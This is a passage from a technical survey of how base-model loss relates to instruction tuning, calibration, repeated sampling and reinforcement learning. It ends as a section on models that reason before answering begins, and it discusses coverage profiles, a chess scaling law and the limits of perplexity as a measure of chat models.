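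No single threshold separates reliable differences in loss from unreliable ones. In these experiments, gaps of up to about 0.1 nats per token did not predict which model would be better after fine-tuning. None of the experiments tested reinforcement learning. When two base models are that close in loss and their training methods differ, it is safer to choose between them by fine-tuning both on a sample of the intended task.

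## Why loss on ordinary text misjudges instruction-tuned models

Fine-tuning can change which of two similar base models is better. It also usually makes loss on ordinary text worse, often by more than the difference between a large model and a small one. In *Information Capacity*, Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) tested open models on 200,000 samples from books, web pages, code and papers, and reported a score that combines compression with the amount of computation used. Solving their formula for the loss gives 0.63 bits per byte for the base version of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and 0.78 for the instruction-tuned version. The tuned model's loss is therefore slightly worse than the 0.77 of the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, which has about a twentieth as many parameters.

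### From typical text to preferred answers

A base model reaches its lowest loss by matching the way people write, including their mistakes and digressions. Instruction tuning trains the model toward a different target. Supervised fine-tuning still teaches it to predict tokens, but the tokens come from example answers in a fairly narrow range of styles. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human preferences or from a program that checks the result.

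Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, use the standard form, in which training maximises

$$J(p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is its reward, $p_0$ is the starting model, p is the model being trained and b is the strength of the penalty. Haque and colleagues start from a model that has already been through supervised tuning, but the mathematics is the same for a base model.

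To find the best possible p, define a new distribution that multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/b}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/b}$$

Solving this for r and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(p)=b\ln Z(x)-b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

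The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the optimum. The loss on an answer, in nats, is then

$$-\ln p^*(y\mid x)=-\ln p_0(y\mid x)-\frac{r(x,y)}{b}+\ln Z(x)$$

Training therefore raises the loss on an answer exactly when the answer's reward is below b ln Z, which is at least the average reward of the starting model's answers. If answers appear in a test set in the proportions the starting model predicts, training can't lower the average loss, and it raises it unless all the answers have the same reward.

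Suppose a model gives a good answer 10% of the time, and good answers earn a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With b = 0.2, Z is 15.7 and the threshold is 0.55. After training, 94% of the model's answers are good. Each good answer takes 3.2 fewer bits to encode than before, and each of the others takes 4.0 more. On text with the original mix of answers, the average answer takes 3.3 more bits, even though the model has become far more useful.

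The formula covers only answers to the prompts used in training. News articles and novels never receive a reward, so their loss changes only because training changes the weights that also predict them. Real training can also end far from the optimum, where correct answers with equal rewards would keep their relative probabilities and none would become less likely than at the start. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked solutions to mathematics problems during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The base model's own early solutions became less likely whether they were right or wrong, so probability was concentrating on a smaller set of solutions than the formula predicts.

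### Sharpening and calibration

If two continuations of a text are equally common, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a loss of one bit. A tuned model may give them 0.9 and 0.1 instead. Its loss is then 0.15 bits when the first occurs and 3.32 bits when the second does, an average of 1.74. Tuning has raised the loss without making the model any worse at identifying what can come next, since it still gives all its probability to the same two continuations. Favouring one of them does no harm in an assistant if both are acceptable.

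This concentration of probability on fewer continuations is called sharpening, and it worsens calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, its predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The tuned model in the example assigns 90% probability to a continuation that occurs half the time. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the effect widely known with two plots of answers to exam questions. Confidence matched accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

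Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied which stage of training harms calibration. They measured calibration by sorting predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. In LLaMA-7B, supervised instruction tuning worsened calibration, even when the model was predicting the next token of ordinary text, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) left it roughly unchanged. Tuning on example answers written by AI models harmed calibration more than tuning on human-written ones. Accuracy stayed about the same in most of the tests, which is consistent with tuning having changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

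Overconfidence doesn't explain all of the extra loss. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with versions trained by RLHF and found that the RLHF models were extremely confident mainly on their own output. When they continued their own writing, their most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. On text written by people, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

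Li and colleagues think this self-predictability is useful because a model that can roughly predict what it will write is less likely to become incoherent in a long answer. A base model instead has to spread probability over the many ways a human writer might continue. When Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers on average, and the shared passages tended to come in the same order. If they are right, making a model better at writing long answers also somewhat raises its loss on other people's text.

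### Base and tuned versions of the same model

*BehaviorBox* (2025) gives a direct comparison on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, papers and encyclopedia articles. All the models in the table read the same text, so the percentage changes apply equally to bits per byte:

| Model | Perplexity per word | Bits per word | Change from 7B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.86 | 3.30 | |
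| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.91 | 3.80 | +15% |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.77 | 3.13 | −5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.80 | 3.29 | |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 12.76 | 3.67 | +12% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 8.76 | 3.13 | −5% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In both families, nearly doubling the model's size lowered the loss, and post-training raised it by two to three times that amount.

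Instruction tuning raises Seed-OSS-36B's loss on ordinary text by 22%. ByteDance released two base versions of this model, one with synthetic instruction data in its pretraining mixture and one without. Their losses differ by only about 0.002 bits per token, compared with 0.59 between the base and tuned versions. Mixing instruction data into ordinary pretraining text evidently does little harm to the loss.

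Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger increases in loss in recent series such as Qwen3 to reinforcement learning, because these models went through several stages of it. But they compared finished models, which also differ in their supervised tuning. Zhu and colleagues' calibration results suggest that the supervised stage is responsible instead.

Supervised training can severely damage a model's ability to predict ordinary text. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on a narrow task, working out how people in a story are related. The models entirely lost their ability to predict Wikipedia text when training changed all the weights. They largely kept it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, although the smaller Pythia models still got worse.

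Reinforcement learning might do less damage partly because it trains on answers to which the model already assigns fairly high probability. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) tested this idea by teaching jigsaw puzzles to a model that handles images and text. The paper compared supervised training on answers from a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning with supervised training on answers from GPT-4o. The base model assigned lower probability to GPT-4o's answers, and training on them caused a larger drop in its accuracy at locating objects in images, a task it could already do. This experiment measured accuracy instead of loss, so it is only indirect evidence. Settling the question would require measuring loss on the same post-cutoff text after each stage of one model's training.

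The extra loss also varies with the type of text. *BehaviorBox* searched for groups of similar words that one version of a model predicted clearly better than the other. It found 26 such groups when comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version, and the chat version did better on 17 of them despite its much higher average loss. The chat version's strengths included narrative style and conversational phrases, while the base version was better at source credits and archive formatting. Much of the increase may therefore come from conventions that matter little to an assistant. But Li and colleagues found that RLHF models had higher perplexity even on conversations between people and assistants. This fits the reward formula, because reinforcement learning favours the best-scoring answers over typical ones.

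### Ranking the correct token

If tuning distorts a model's probabilities, evaluators can record the correct token's rank instead of its probability. A token has rank 1 if the model gives it the highest probability, rank 2 if one other token has a higher probability, and so on. Shannon's guessing game scored people in this way.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) presents a test of specialist knowledge built on this principle. A program extracts key phrases from scientific papers, finds sentences about each phrase and cuts them off just before a technical term. For example, one sentence stops after "Experience", and the model should continue with "Replay", which completes the name of a reinforcement learning method. The score is the average rank the model gives the correct terms, excluding extreme values.

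To validate the test, they wrote 281 similar questions from a textbook on deep learning and had Claude Sonnet 4 write a larger set. Across six base models, scores on the textbook questions correlated at 0.99 with scores on the automatic test and at 0.91 with scores on Claude's questions. With only six models, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. They then used Claude's questions as the reference for other subjects.

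In the main comparison, Sharma and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on economics, each in a base and a chat version. Among the base models, perplexity agreed well with the reference ranking. Among the chat models, perplexity was unreliable, but the rank-based test still agreed with the reference. Three other subjects gave similar results.

However, the comparison is biased towards rank, because the reference questions also use rank and ask for technical terms, whereas Sharma and colleagues calculated perplexity over every token in a separate collection of papers. Choosing informative tokens may therefore matter as much as replacing probabilities with ranks. In another of their experiments, which trained Llama-2-7B on one subject after another, the technical terms' probabilities and ranks followed similar trends. A fairer test would compare rank and log probability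 on the same tokens in chat models.

Rank also shows declines that sharpening can't explain. Most chat models ranked the correct terms lower than their base versions did, especially Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B declined less and occasionally improved. Li and colleagues also had Llama 2 and its chat version play Shannon's game with the last words of story passages, and the chat version again ranked the right word lower.

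### What the repairs recover and distort

The simplest fix is to change the temperature, a setting that makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident. Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If tuning squared all the probabilities and rescaled them, turning 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.69 and 0.31, a temperature of 2 would restore the original values exactly.

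Temperature can't remove a preference for one continuation over another. In the earlier example, a temperature of 2 turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, and the average loss falls from 1.74 bits to 1.21. Only an infinite temperature would bring it back to one bit, and that would make every token in the vocabulary equally likely. Temperature also can't correct a poor ranking, because it never changes the order of the tokens. Rescaling therefore can't undo all the damage in the many chat models that have lower ranks.

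Base models don't need this temperature correction. Yuan and colleagues tested 14 of them at three temperatures, and each had its lowest loss at the ordinary setting of 1. For Qwen3-8B, the loss was 2.87 bits per token at a temperature of 1, 3.17 at 0.7 and 3.05 at 1.3. Evaluators who rescale tuned models would have to choose each model's temperature on separate text, and a single value could make a model underconfident on code while leaving it overconfident on fiction.

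Rank handles the example better. The two continuations are equally common, so the correct one has rank 1 half the time and rank 2 half the time, and the average is 1.5 however much more probability the tuned model gives one of them. But rank also ignores useful confidence. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 scores the same as one that gives it 0.30, provided no other token is more likely. Shannon's upper bound converts ranks into bits, which gives a real compression score, though usually a worse one than a base model's ordinary loss because ranks omit the probabilities. Calculating exact ranks also requires the model's full ordering of tokens, which commercial APIs rarely provide.

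The input format can also add to the loss. Chat models are trained on conversations with special markers around each message, and after the marker that opens their own turn, they assign high probability to a helpful answer. A news article in that position is an unlikely reply. Leaving out the markers avoids this mismatch, but it tests the model in a setting its users rarely see. It also doesn't restore the base model's loss, since the large increases in *BehaviorBox* and in Yuan and colleagues' results come from tests on plain text. Zhu and colleagues instead put "Finish this sentence:" before the text when they tested tuned models, but the score then depends partly on how the model responds to the instruction.

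A more thorough fix is to train the tuned model briefly on plain text before measuring its loss. Format Annealing does the reverse, teaching base models an answer format before they are tested on a benchmark. Li and colleagues trained both base and RLHF models on text from the same sources as their test sets, and the RLHF models remained worse at predicting text, even in conversations with assistants. Such training also changes what is being measured. The model may lose some abilities it gained from tuning, and its score partly reflects how quickly it learned the new text. If that text is recent, it also moves the training cutoff.

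### Does tuning hide knowledge or remove it?

In the ideal case of the reward formula, tuning adds a preference to the base model without removing any of its knowledge. Anyone who knew the reward of every answer could recover the base model exactly by multiplying p\* by $e^{-r/b}$ and rescaling the result.

Real tuning seems to do more than that, since many chat models rank the correct token lower than their base versions do. A strong preference could also change this ranking without erasing knowledge. If that were the cause, a little training on plain text should restore the old predictions, but it didn't in Li and colleagues' experiment. They note that this shows only that recovery isn't easy, and their models date from 2023 and early 2024.

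The kind of knowledge a model has lost also matters. A model that has forgotten how archives format their records will have higher loss on archives, but it may answer questions about history as well as before. Sharma and colleagues' results are more worrying because their test covers technical terms, though a chat model may rank a term lower only because it would phrase the sentence differently. Asking the base and tuned versions for the same facts in several formats would help separate lost knowledge from a change of style.

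Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by comparing the loss of base versions instead. Tan and colleagues limit Uncheatable Eval to base models because compression doesn't measure the instruction-following ability that models gain in post-training. But developers don't always release base versions. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Microsoft's Phi-4 have open weights but no public base versions, so Yuan and colleagues left both out of their ranking.

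## What pretraining loss predicts about repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

Measuring a base model's loss avoids the distortions of post-training, but most people use post-trained models, and many let a model try the same problem several times. A base model's loss is therefore more useful if it also predicts the results of repeated sampling and reinforcement learning. In experiments that keep the type of training data and the task fixed, it predicts these results very well. In theory, the prediction could still fail, because a model can lower its average loss while making rare good answers less likely.

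### Sampling many answers and rewarding the right ones

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a problem and keeps the one that scores highest on some test, such as a program that checks the final number. If the test is reliable, the method succeeds whenever at least one of the N answers is right. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They usually draw more than k answers to reduce noise. If c of n answers to a problem are correct, the chance that a random selection of k includes a correct one is

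$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 32, this gives 6% for k = 1 and 44% for k = 8.

Models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% at every k. A model that solves each problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is 99.6%.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards also starts from sampled answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result are made more likely, and those with a negative result less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer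 gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

If all eight attempts are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts produces a right answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. Like best-of-N sampling, this kind of training therefore depends on the base model being likely enough to produce a good answer in a limited number of samples.

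### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turned this requirement into a quantity that they could compare with loss. Let P(y | x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x in the training data, and let Q(y | x) be the model's probability for it. The coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

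Coverage can be measured by the share of answers in the data whose probability under the model is at least N times lower than their probability in the data. A lower share means better coverage. If a prompt has only one answer in the data and the model gives it a probability of 1/1000, the answer counts as missed for every N up to 1,000. A user will probably find it in 2,000 samples, but probably not in 20.

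Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to do about as well as the answers it is compared with. The training data must also contain good answers, but they needn't be common. If 10% of the answers in the data are correct and Cov at N/10 is ε, the error of best-of-N sampling is at most about 10ε.

The coverage profile and the Kullback–Leibler divergence both depend on the ratio r = P/Q. The divergence is the average of ln r over answers from the data, while coverage measures how often r is very large. A short argument connects them. The function ln r − 1 + 1/r is never negative, and its average over answers from the data is at most the divergence. Every answer with r ≥ N contributes at least ln N − 1 + 1/N to that average, so for N above e,

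$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{\ln N-1+1/N}\le\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}{\ln(N/e)}$$

A low enough loss therefore guarantees good coverage. If ε′ is the error a user will accept, the number of samples that the bound calls for is roughly

$$N\approx\exp\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\varepsilon'}\right)$$

The divergence here is summed over the whole answer. A model with an avoidable loss of 0.01 nats per token has a divergence of 2 nats on a 200-token answer. For an error of 0.1, the formula gives $e^{20}$ samples, or about 500 million. An answer twice as long, with the same loss per token, has a divergence of 4 nats, which squares the number of samples to about 2 × 10¹⁷.

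Nobody could draw that many samples, but repeated sampling often works with a few dozen. The bound describes the worst case, in which the model's errors are all on answers to which it assigns about N times too little probability. Chen and colleagues show that such cases exist, so a general bound based on divergence alone can't be much better.

### Good coverage with infinite divergence

The paper's simplest example of the opposite case has only two possible answers, 0 and 1. Suppose that 1 makes up one answer in a thousand and that the training set has 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the training set contains no 1s. In that case, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives 1 a probability of zero, so its divergence is infinite. But the model misses only the answer 1, so its coverage profile is 0.001 for every N, and it fails on one prompt in a thousand. With several thousand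 examples, the model would almost certainly have seen a few 1s and estimated their frequency to within about a factor of two.

Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. A model trained by next-token prediction can reach good coverage with much less data than it needs to reach low divergence. Their bound on coverage doesn't depend directly on answer length, and part of it shrinks as N grows. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's weights matches the data exactly, which is unlikely for real text.

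One experiment tested the effect of length by training small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers. In 94% of the graphs, only one path was possible. Another 5% had two open nodes in half of their layers, and the rule for choosing the right one was too difficult for the model to learn. A model that guesses loses ln 2 nats at each of these forks. Averaged over all graphs, that adds 0.14 nats to the divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 nats with 24, but the difficult graphs make up at most 5% of the answers at any length. In the experiment, the final divergence grew in proportion to the number of layers, while coverage stayed about the same.

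### When loss improves and coverage worsens

In a second graph experiment, the two measures conflicted. Each graph had eight layers of four nodes between the start and the end. In six layers, only one node led onwards. In the other two, an even-numbered node and an odd-numbered node both did, so there were four valid paths, but the training data used only one of them. In 90% of the graphs, this path took even nodes in even layers and odd nodes in odd layers, and in the other 10% it did the reverse. Telling which rule applied required a calculation over half of the graph's nodes, which the model couldn't learn.

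The model had previously trained on an equal mixture of these two kinds of graph and a third kind with random paths. As it then trained on the 90/10 mixture, its divergence fell steadily, but its coverage improved until partway through and then got worse.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model has learned both rules but can't tell which one applies, so it follows the common rule with the same probability for every graph:

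| Probability of the common rule | Divergence in nats | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cov at N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% | 10% |

Matching the 90/10 mixture halves the divergence and greatly improves the first attempt, but it also makes the rarer rule so unlikely that eight samples often miss it. Someone who could check the answers and make eight attempts would do better with the higher-loss model. This fits the experiment, where divergence and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, and coverage predicted it better for large N.

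The researchers designed this task to produce the conflict, so it can't show how often the conflict occurs in real pretraining. Coverage is also hard to measure on real text because, like divergence, it depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown.

Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the candidate models with each other instead. For each model and each rival, evaluators count the held-out answers to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability. They then choose the model whose highest count against any rival is lowest. This method uses the same log probabilities as an ordinary loss measurement. In the graph experiment, it selected better versions for repeated sampling than choosing by lowest divergence did.

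Even this method uses the probability of each complete answer. A model may assign low probability to the test set's solution but reach the same result in another way, so its coverage of correct results can be better than its coverage of particular texts. Chen and colleagues also note that nobody knows the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning.

### A scaling law from chess

In chess, the conflict hardly appears. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, in the same stages as a language model. Each model first learned to predict the next move, then learned from examples to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, it practised on puzzles by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

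Chess makes it practical to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 36 pretrained models in four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, that had trained on different numbers of games. They measured loss on held-out human games and pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

After the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with lower pretraining loss nearly always solved more puzzles. Reinforcement learning strengthened this link in these experiments. The rank correlation between loss and pass@1 was −0.93 after a small amount of reinforcement learning and −0.99 after the largest amount. The exponential curve relating loss to the score also fitted much better after long training than before any reinforcement learning.

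If L is the pretraining loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on reinforcement learning, M is the model's size and T is the number of pretraining tokens, the fitted law is

$$\text{pass@1}=f(L)+g(M,T)\,(\log_{10}C-20)$$

$$f(L)=0.031+130\,e^{-12.85\,L}$$

The function f gives the score after 10²⁰ operations, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The formula for f gives 14% at a loss of 0.55, 24% at 0.50 and 43% at 0.45. This curve has nearly the same exponential shape as the one Xuyang and colleagues found for base models' coding scores.

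The gain g grew mainly with the amount of pretraining text and had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of T. When Shen and colleagues refitted the law with one model size left out each time, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while a model ten times as large raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Models with more pretraining therefore started reinforcement learning from a better position and also improved faster.

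The law predicts new runs accurately when they fall within the range of the data. When Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time and predicted its scores from its measured loss, the typical error was 1.0 percentage point. It was 1.9 points when they estimated the loss from the model's size and training tokens instead of measuring it. When they left out all the 680-million-parameter models and predicted their scores from the smaller ones, the error rose to 4.8 points. This last figure is the most relevant to extending the law to larger models, but it covers only a step from 200 to 680 million parameters.

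The straight-line relation with log C also can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%. On easy puzzles the strongest models were already close to their limit, which made their gains look small. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate the final ceiling. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

Reinforcement learning had much less effect on pass@16. It helped the smallest models early in training, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. Further pretraining was often a better way to raise pass@16. Before reinforcement learning, loss predicted pass@16 somewhat better than pass@1, and lower loss went with better coverage, unlike in the graph experiment.

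Chess has a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and its moves don't depend on general knowledge or a choice of wording. To check the chess result on ordinary language, Shen and colleagues trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly from mathematical web pages. They took 14 versions of the model from this run, at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same post-training on mathematics problems. Versions with lower loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and versions that had seen more tokens improved faster.

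They also lowered the learning rate to zero for every version before post-training, which avoids the flaw in Springer and colleagues' comparison of OLMo-1B versions. But all 14 versions are the same size and come from one run, so loss falls whenever the number of tokens rises, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also uses far fewer than the 2.3 trillion tokens after which Springer and colleagues found that further pretraining did harm.

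### Sharpening or discovery?

The flat pass@16 curves bear on a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. According to Shen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mainly sharpens a model, making it more reliable at giving answers it could already produce. Their evidence was that base models matched or beat their trained versions when k was large. Others have reported that models learn to combine old skills into new ones. If sharpening is all that happens, the base model's coverage limits what reinforcement learning can achieve.

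Shen and colleagues studied chess, where researchers can compute the probability a model gives to every legal move. They compared these probabilities before and after reinforcement learning in a model with 50 million parameters. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly reinforced correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already ranked first. Gains on some hard puzzles and losses on others can leave pass@16 almost unchanged.

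The best-fitting single change of temperature, to about 0.74, accounted for only 17% of the difference between the two sets of move probabilities. Training had therefore changed the order and balance of the moves in ways that differed from puzzle to puzzle.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* reports that reinforcement learning improved performance on math problems whose correct solutions were already likely under the base model, but worsened it on problems with low success rates.

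The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that comes before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to versions of a 1-billion-parameter model saved during pretraining on 50 billion tokens. This raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, but when they trained the model on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that a model which has already seen solutions to the same questions has less left to discover. Shen and colleagues always trained on examples first, which may be one reason their pass@16 curves were flat.

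Part of the rise in pass@32 may come from learning the answer format. Bansal and colleagues put eight worked examples in the base model's prompt to help it with the format, but their reinforcement learning also rewarded correct formatting. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found a format effect in one of its two base models, which tended to improve more on problems where it had often failed to state a final answer (a correlation of 0.26). So a higher pass@k after training isn't always a sign of new reasoning.

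### Pass@k and pretraining compute as predictors

Bansal and colleagues found that a version's pass@k before reinforcement learning was a good predictor of its pass@k afterwards, both on school mathematics and on harder competition problems. Even after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs from versions this early did not improve at all, and the 18% figure excludes them.

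On the competition problems, a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same text, scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning but gained no more from it than the 1-billion-parameter model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining produced much larger gains. This agrees with the chess law, in which the gain depends more on pretraining data than on size. An important difference between two base models therefore might not show up in their loss on general text, since a model can improve on such text without learning much more mathematics.

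Pass@k measures the relevant ability directly, but it isn't clear that it predicts better than loss, because most of the versions Bansal and colleagues compared came from the same pretraining runs, where loss normally falls as pass@k rises. Pass@k also needs problems with checkable answers, and lucky guesses inflate it. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 99% chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts.

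It is harder to predict which individual problems a model will get better at solving. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* examined problems that a base model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of its attempts (usually 256 per problem). Separate reinforcement learning runs tended to produce gains on the same problems. These gains were easier to predict from which problems existing trained models had learned to solve than from signals available before training. For a new base model, developers might therefore learn more from one trial run than from further analysis of its probabilities.

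In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of post-trained models from many developers and related them to pretraining computation rather than loss. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that should lie above the scores of 98% of models with a given amount of computation. The curve estimates what good post-training can achieve. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves give 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics.

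Zhang and colleagues describe the curves for four of the six benchmarks as stable because the share of later models below each curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose test, since only 2% of models should be above the curve and anything from 0% to 4% would pass. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that did not depend on computation.

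The mathematics curve has moved so much that its 54% estimate is already out of date. In a separate analysis that includes newer models, the estimated limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the period to 94% at the end. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, so the two estimates describe similar models. Some of the newer models may have used more computation or trained on problems similar to those in the test. On MMLU-Pro, the latest limit for this size was only 52%, close to the earlier curve's estimate.

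Base models were already near the limit on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. A measurement taken at the end of pretraining is therefore likely to stay informative about knowledge for longer. In mathematics, better post-training changed the results so much that no fixed conversion from that measurement to a final score could last.

### From one training recipe to many

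The graph and chess results are compatible because their training data differs. In the graph experiment, the model could lower its average loss while getting worse at a rare kind of problem. In the chess experiment, all the pretraining data came from the same kind of game, and predicting moves well helps with almost every puzzle. Loss should be a good guide to performance on the final task when the held-out text requires the same skills and the models differ mainly in size or amount of training. It becomes less reliable when developers change the data mixture, especially if the task depends on a small part of it.

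*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that Llama, Mistral and Qwen models responded very differently to identical post-training. It also found that reinforcement learning tended to produce better results when loss on held-out examples had eventually risen during the preceding supervised fine-tuning. Whether lower loss predicts better or worse results therefore depends on the training stage at which evaluators measure it.

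*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained with a less reliable reward, which was given for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. Training broke down by step 40 in the Llama base model and by step 200 in the Qwen base model. How widely a model spread its probability at the start did not predict how well training went.

None of these studies settles how reliably loss predicts the results of reinforcement learning across model families. That would require taking base models from several developers, measuring their loss on the same post-cutoff text, giving them all the same reinforcement learning and comparing the results. The models would need to include pairs with similar loss but different pretraining data, because a wide range of model sizes would by itself produce a strong correlation between loss and final scores.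 Measuring pass@k before reinforcement learning would show whether it predicts the final scores better than loss does. The models would also have to be much larger than those in the chess and mathematics experiments, which had at most about 4 billion parameters.

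## Long reasoning and agents with tools

Developers have used reinforcement learning to train recent models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and have connected models to tools such as web browsers and command lines. Held-out loss does not measure how well a model does either, because the model has to predict each token immediately, without first writing out reasoning or using a tool.

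Suppose a held-out article contains the sentence "37 times 46 is 1702". A model that can't do this multiplication in one step may give the answer a probability of 1/1000, which adds about ten bits to its loss. The same model might get the answer right almost every time after writing that 37 × 40 is 1480 and 37 × 6 is 222. Its loss on the article is still high, because the article gives the answer without these steps.

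In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, on MMLU-Pro. It answered the questions immediately in one test and reasoned first in the other:

| Subject | Immediate answer | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36.5% | 86.0% | 49.5 points |
| Physics | 34.5% | 80.0% | 45.5 points |
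| Chemistry | 34.0% | 74.5% | 40.5 points |
| History | 54.0% | 61.5% | 7.5 points |
| Law | 37.0% | 42.0% | 5.0 points |
| Psychology | 62.0% | 64.5% | 2.5 points |
| All 14 subjects | 48.4% | 68.9% | 20.5 points |

Both columns come from the same weights, so both sets of scores correspond to a single held-out loss. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 56.5% when it answered immediately. More than doubling the size therefore added eight points, while reasoning added 20.

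### The loss of a model that thinks first

In principle, loss can include reasoning. Let x be the text so far, y the next token and z a thought, meaning any passage the model might write before predicting y. The probability of y is then an average over all possible thoughts, weighted by how likely the model is to have them:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible thoughts of 1,000 tokens each. Evaluators can instead sample a few thoughts, measure the loss on y after each one and take the average. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the expected result is never lower than the true loss:

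$$-\log_2 p(y\mid x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\left[-\log_2 p(y\mid x,z)\right]$$

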